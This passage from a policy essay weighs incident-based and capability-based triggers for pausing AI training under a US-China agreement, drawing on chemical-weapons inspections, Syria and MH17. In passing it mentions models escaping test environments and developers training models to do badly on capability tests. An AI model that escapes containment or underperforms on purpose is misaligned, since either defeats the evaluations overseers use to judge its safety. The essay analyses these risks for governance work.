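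Unlike the Syrian mechanism, a coalition of willing countries therefore cannot be shut down by the state it accuses, but that state can more easily call it biased. A coalition also depends on evidence that the accused does not control, such as witnesses who saw a missile launcher on a public road. An AI incident may leave little evidence of this kind, because the decisive record of an agent's behaviour may be on one company's computers.

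### Incident triggers and capability triggers

Committing in advance to act on a finding raises the stakes of that finding. Wilkinson and colleagues want draft agreements ready for use in a crisis, with a fixed core and optional parts that governments can match to the event. They point to the 2016 amendment that added a group of greenhouse gases to the ozone treaty. The United States had a full draft years before other governments were ready to accept it. They admit that governments would still need the political will to use such a draft. Brookings is more doubtful about reaching advance agreement with China soon. It argues that the next phase of the official talks can't reasonably be expected to produce red lines on matters such as cyber operations and model theft.

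If the two governments did try to agree in advance, they might both commit to pausing certain training if a defined trigger occurred. The trigger could be an incident, such as a serious loss of control, or a measured capability, such as any model being able to break out of a standard test environment without help.

An incident trigger needs someone to certify that an incident happened and what caused it, and much of the evidence will belong to the accused. If the trigger requires both governments to agree, either can block it. If it requires only one, a government that is behind in the race could invoke it on weak evidence, or even stage an incident, to slow the leader down.

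A capability trigger avoids arguments about cause and blame. The parties also agree in advance on part of what the result would mean for the future, which is the fifth question. Evaluators can repeat a test if someone doubts the result, which they couldn't do exactly with an accident. But the evaluators still need to be competent and acceptable to both sides. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, at least nine American bodies have some role in governing advanced AI, and none is clearly responsible for evaluating models. China has a similar problem. An American order of June 2026 began to create a classified process for evaluating cyber abilities, but participation is voluntary, and Beijing could hardly check a classified result. A state can also block a capability trigger by refusing access to its models.

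Both triggers give states a reason to hide things. Suppose a pause would cost a state *c*. If it conceals an incident, there is a probability *p* that others find out, in which case it must pause anyway and pay a penalty *f*. Disclosure is then the cheaper choice only if

*c* < *p*(*c* + *f*), or equivalently *f* > *c*(1 − *p*)/*p*

If others would discover half of all concealed incidents, the penalty for concealment has to exceed the loss from the pause. If they would discover only a fifth, it has to exceed four times that loss. Few governments would agree to such a penalty, so a demanding incident trigger could leave both sides knowing less than they would without one. A capability trigger has a milder version of this problem, because a developer could avoid running the test, submit a weakened model, or train a model to do badly on it. Evaluators can at least schedule tests, unlike the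 discovery of a secret accident.

A combination of the two might work better than either alone. A reported incident would require only small steps, such as preserving records, notifying the other side and answering technical questions. Because *c* would be small, there would be less reason to hide anything. The incident would also prompt evaluators to test both countries' leading models for the same behaviour, and only the results could lead to a pause. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, for example, they would test whether American and Chinese models could escape from a similar test environment. This would keep blame out of the decision and make it harder for either government to conclude that only its rival's systems were unsafe. Evaluators could do much of this by setting tasks for the models, without seeing the trained parameters that China refuses to expose, but they would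 still have to make sure that each developer had submitted its real model.

The treaty banning chemical weapons prevents an accused state from blocking an inspection on its own. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's 41-member executive council vote to stop it. However, no state had requested such an inspection by 2025, even during the war in Syria, perhaps because governments hesitate to use a power that others could later use on them.

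### If the accused state never agrees

An investigation can be useful even when the accused state rejects its findings, because it also informs everyone else. The findings on Syria and MH17 did not change the position of the governments they blamed, but they gave other countries grounds for sanctions, gave courts evidence, and gave the victims' families an account of what had happened. In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights after the organization's own investigators had blamed the Syrian air force.

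Third countries could have more influence over AI than their own models give them, because the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply equipment, memory or chips that developers depend on. They could make some of that trade conditional on how a country handled an incident. To do so, they would need findings they trusted, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to be a neutral source. A public finding could also strengthen people inside the accused country who already wanted stricter rules, although a government that controls its press can limit this effect.

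But outside pressure is a poor substitute for agreement when the aim is to limit AI development mutually. Other countries could punish Syria without its consent, but they could not easily make the United States or China stop training a model. A state that thought a finding was false or unfair might also respond to pressure by relying less on foreign suppliers.
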